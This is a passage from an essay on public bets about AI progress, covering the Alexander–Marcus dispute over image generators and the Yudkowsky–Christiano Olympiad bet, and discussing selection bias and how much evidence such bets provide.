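Marcus's first, more personal objection in the comments was that Alexander had beaten an unknown commenter and made it sound as if he had answered Marcus. Another reader replied that the bet captured a disagreement between Alexander and Vitor, and that there was no reason it should settle anyone else's. Marcus pointed out that the post mentions him by name. The reader and Marcus were both right. Alexander was entitled to celebrate beating Vitor, but he also used the win in a wider argument that the terms of their bet couldn't settle.

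That reader also ran some of Marcus's older tests. The image generator in ChatGPT correctly drew a stack of coloured blocks and a horse riding a cowboy, but made many mistakes with a woman writing with her left hand and wearing a watch that showed 3:20. The reader concluded that the generator could now tell "an X with a Y" from "a Y with an X", the problem people had complained about most. That conclusion fairly describes what changed between 2022 and 2025, though it is a weaker claim than mastery.

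In a later open thread on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander replied that his post had already addressed all of Marcus's objections, and pointed to the passage about the harder prompt. That passage compares the AI to a person trying to remember a long request after hearing it once, though Alexander admits he can't prove it. It addresses the counterexamples, but not contamination or small samples.

#### A bet with the opposite bias

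Marcus ended by proposing a new bet. He had found half a dozen clear failures in less than an hour, and predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027 because of limits inherent in language models.

Without more precise terms, this would be as unfair to AI as Alexander's bet was generous to it. Alexander could win with one good picture in ten. If Marcus tried one prompt a minute for an hour, he would find about six failures in a model that was right 90% of the time. A better test would draw 100 prompts at random from a large set that neither man had tested, allow one attempt at each, and use an agreed pass mark. Even then, the result wouldn't show whether the failures came from inherent limits or from problems developers hadn't yet fixed.

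In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus discusses a proposed bet that depended on whether a future AGI was a "descendant" of today's language models. He wrote that if the AGI turned out to be half language model and half symbolic program, both sides could claim victory. A bet worded this loosely could leave each side more confident than before.

### Which bets people make and publicise

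The bets people make are not a random sample of their disagreements. Yudkowsky named several outcomes that he thought less likely than Christiano did, including the world economy doubling over a four-year period before the end of the world. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but saw no satisfying way to pay Yudkowsky, who would win only when the end was close. They had also looked for claims that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, but found none that would be settled in time. So they bet on a mathematics contest, which was easy to judge but far from their main disagreement.

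Agreement also prevents some bets from being made. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander declined a bet Marcus offered in 2022 because he agreed with Marcus's prediction. A list of wins and losses will omit this exchange, even though it is evidence of what both men believed.

People can also choose opponents who are easy to beat. Vitor's claim that the problem was comparable to building human-level AI was unusually strong. Alexander's win counts against that claim, but much less against a critic's prediction of steady progress on simple scenes and continued trouble with hard ones.

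Bettors get too much credit for their wins when they hide their losses. Choosing the question doesn't by itself cause this problem, as long as both sides choose before they know the answer and report the result. Suppose 20 people with no forecasting skill each make five independent even-odds bets. Each has a 1 in 32 chance of winning all five, so there is a 47% chance that at least one of them does. If only that person writes about it, readers will see a perfect record. Alexander's terms helped guard against this by requiring him to announce the result on his blog whether he won or lost.

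Christiano wanted a larger set of bets because credit accumulates slowly. If he gave 8% and Yudkowsky gave 16% on many independent questions, and 16% was correct, Yudkowsky would gain an average of 0.05 bits per question and need about 67 questions to build a tenfold advantage. If their figures were 33% and 67%, and 67% was correct, ten questions would be enough.

The questions have to be separate, however. The 2025 Olympiad gold medals decided Christiano's prediction, met one of the milestones in Barnett's 2026 bet and presumably settled the $500 bet with Vassar. Someone who took the optimistic side of all three could claim three wins, but treating those wins as independent evidence would count the same two medals three times.
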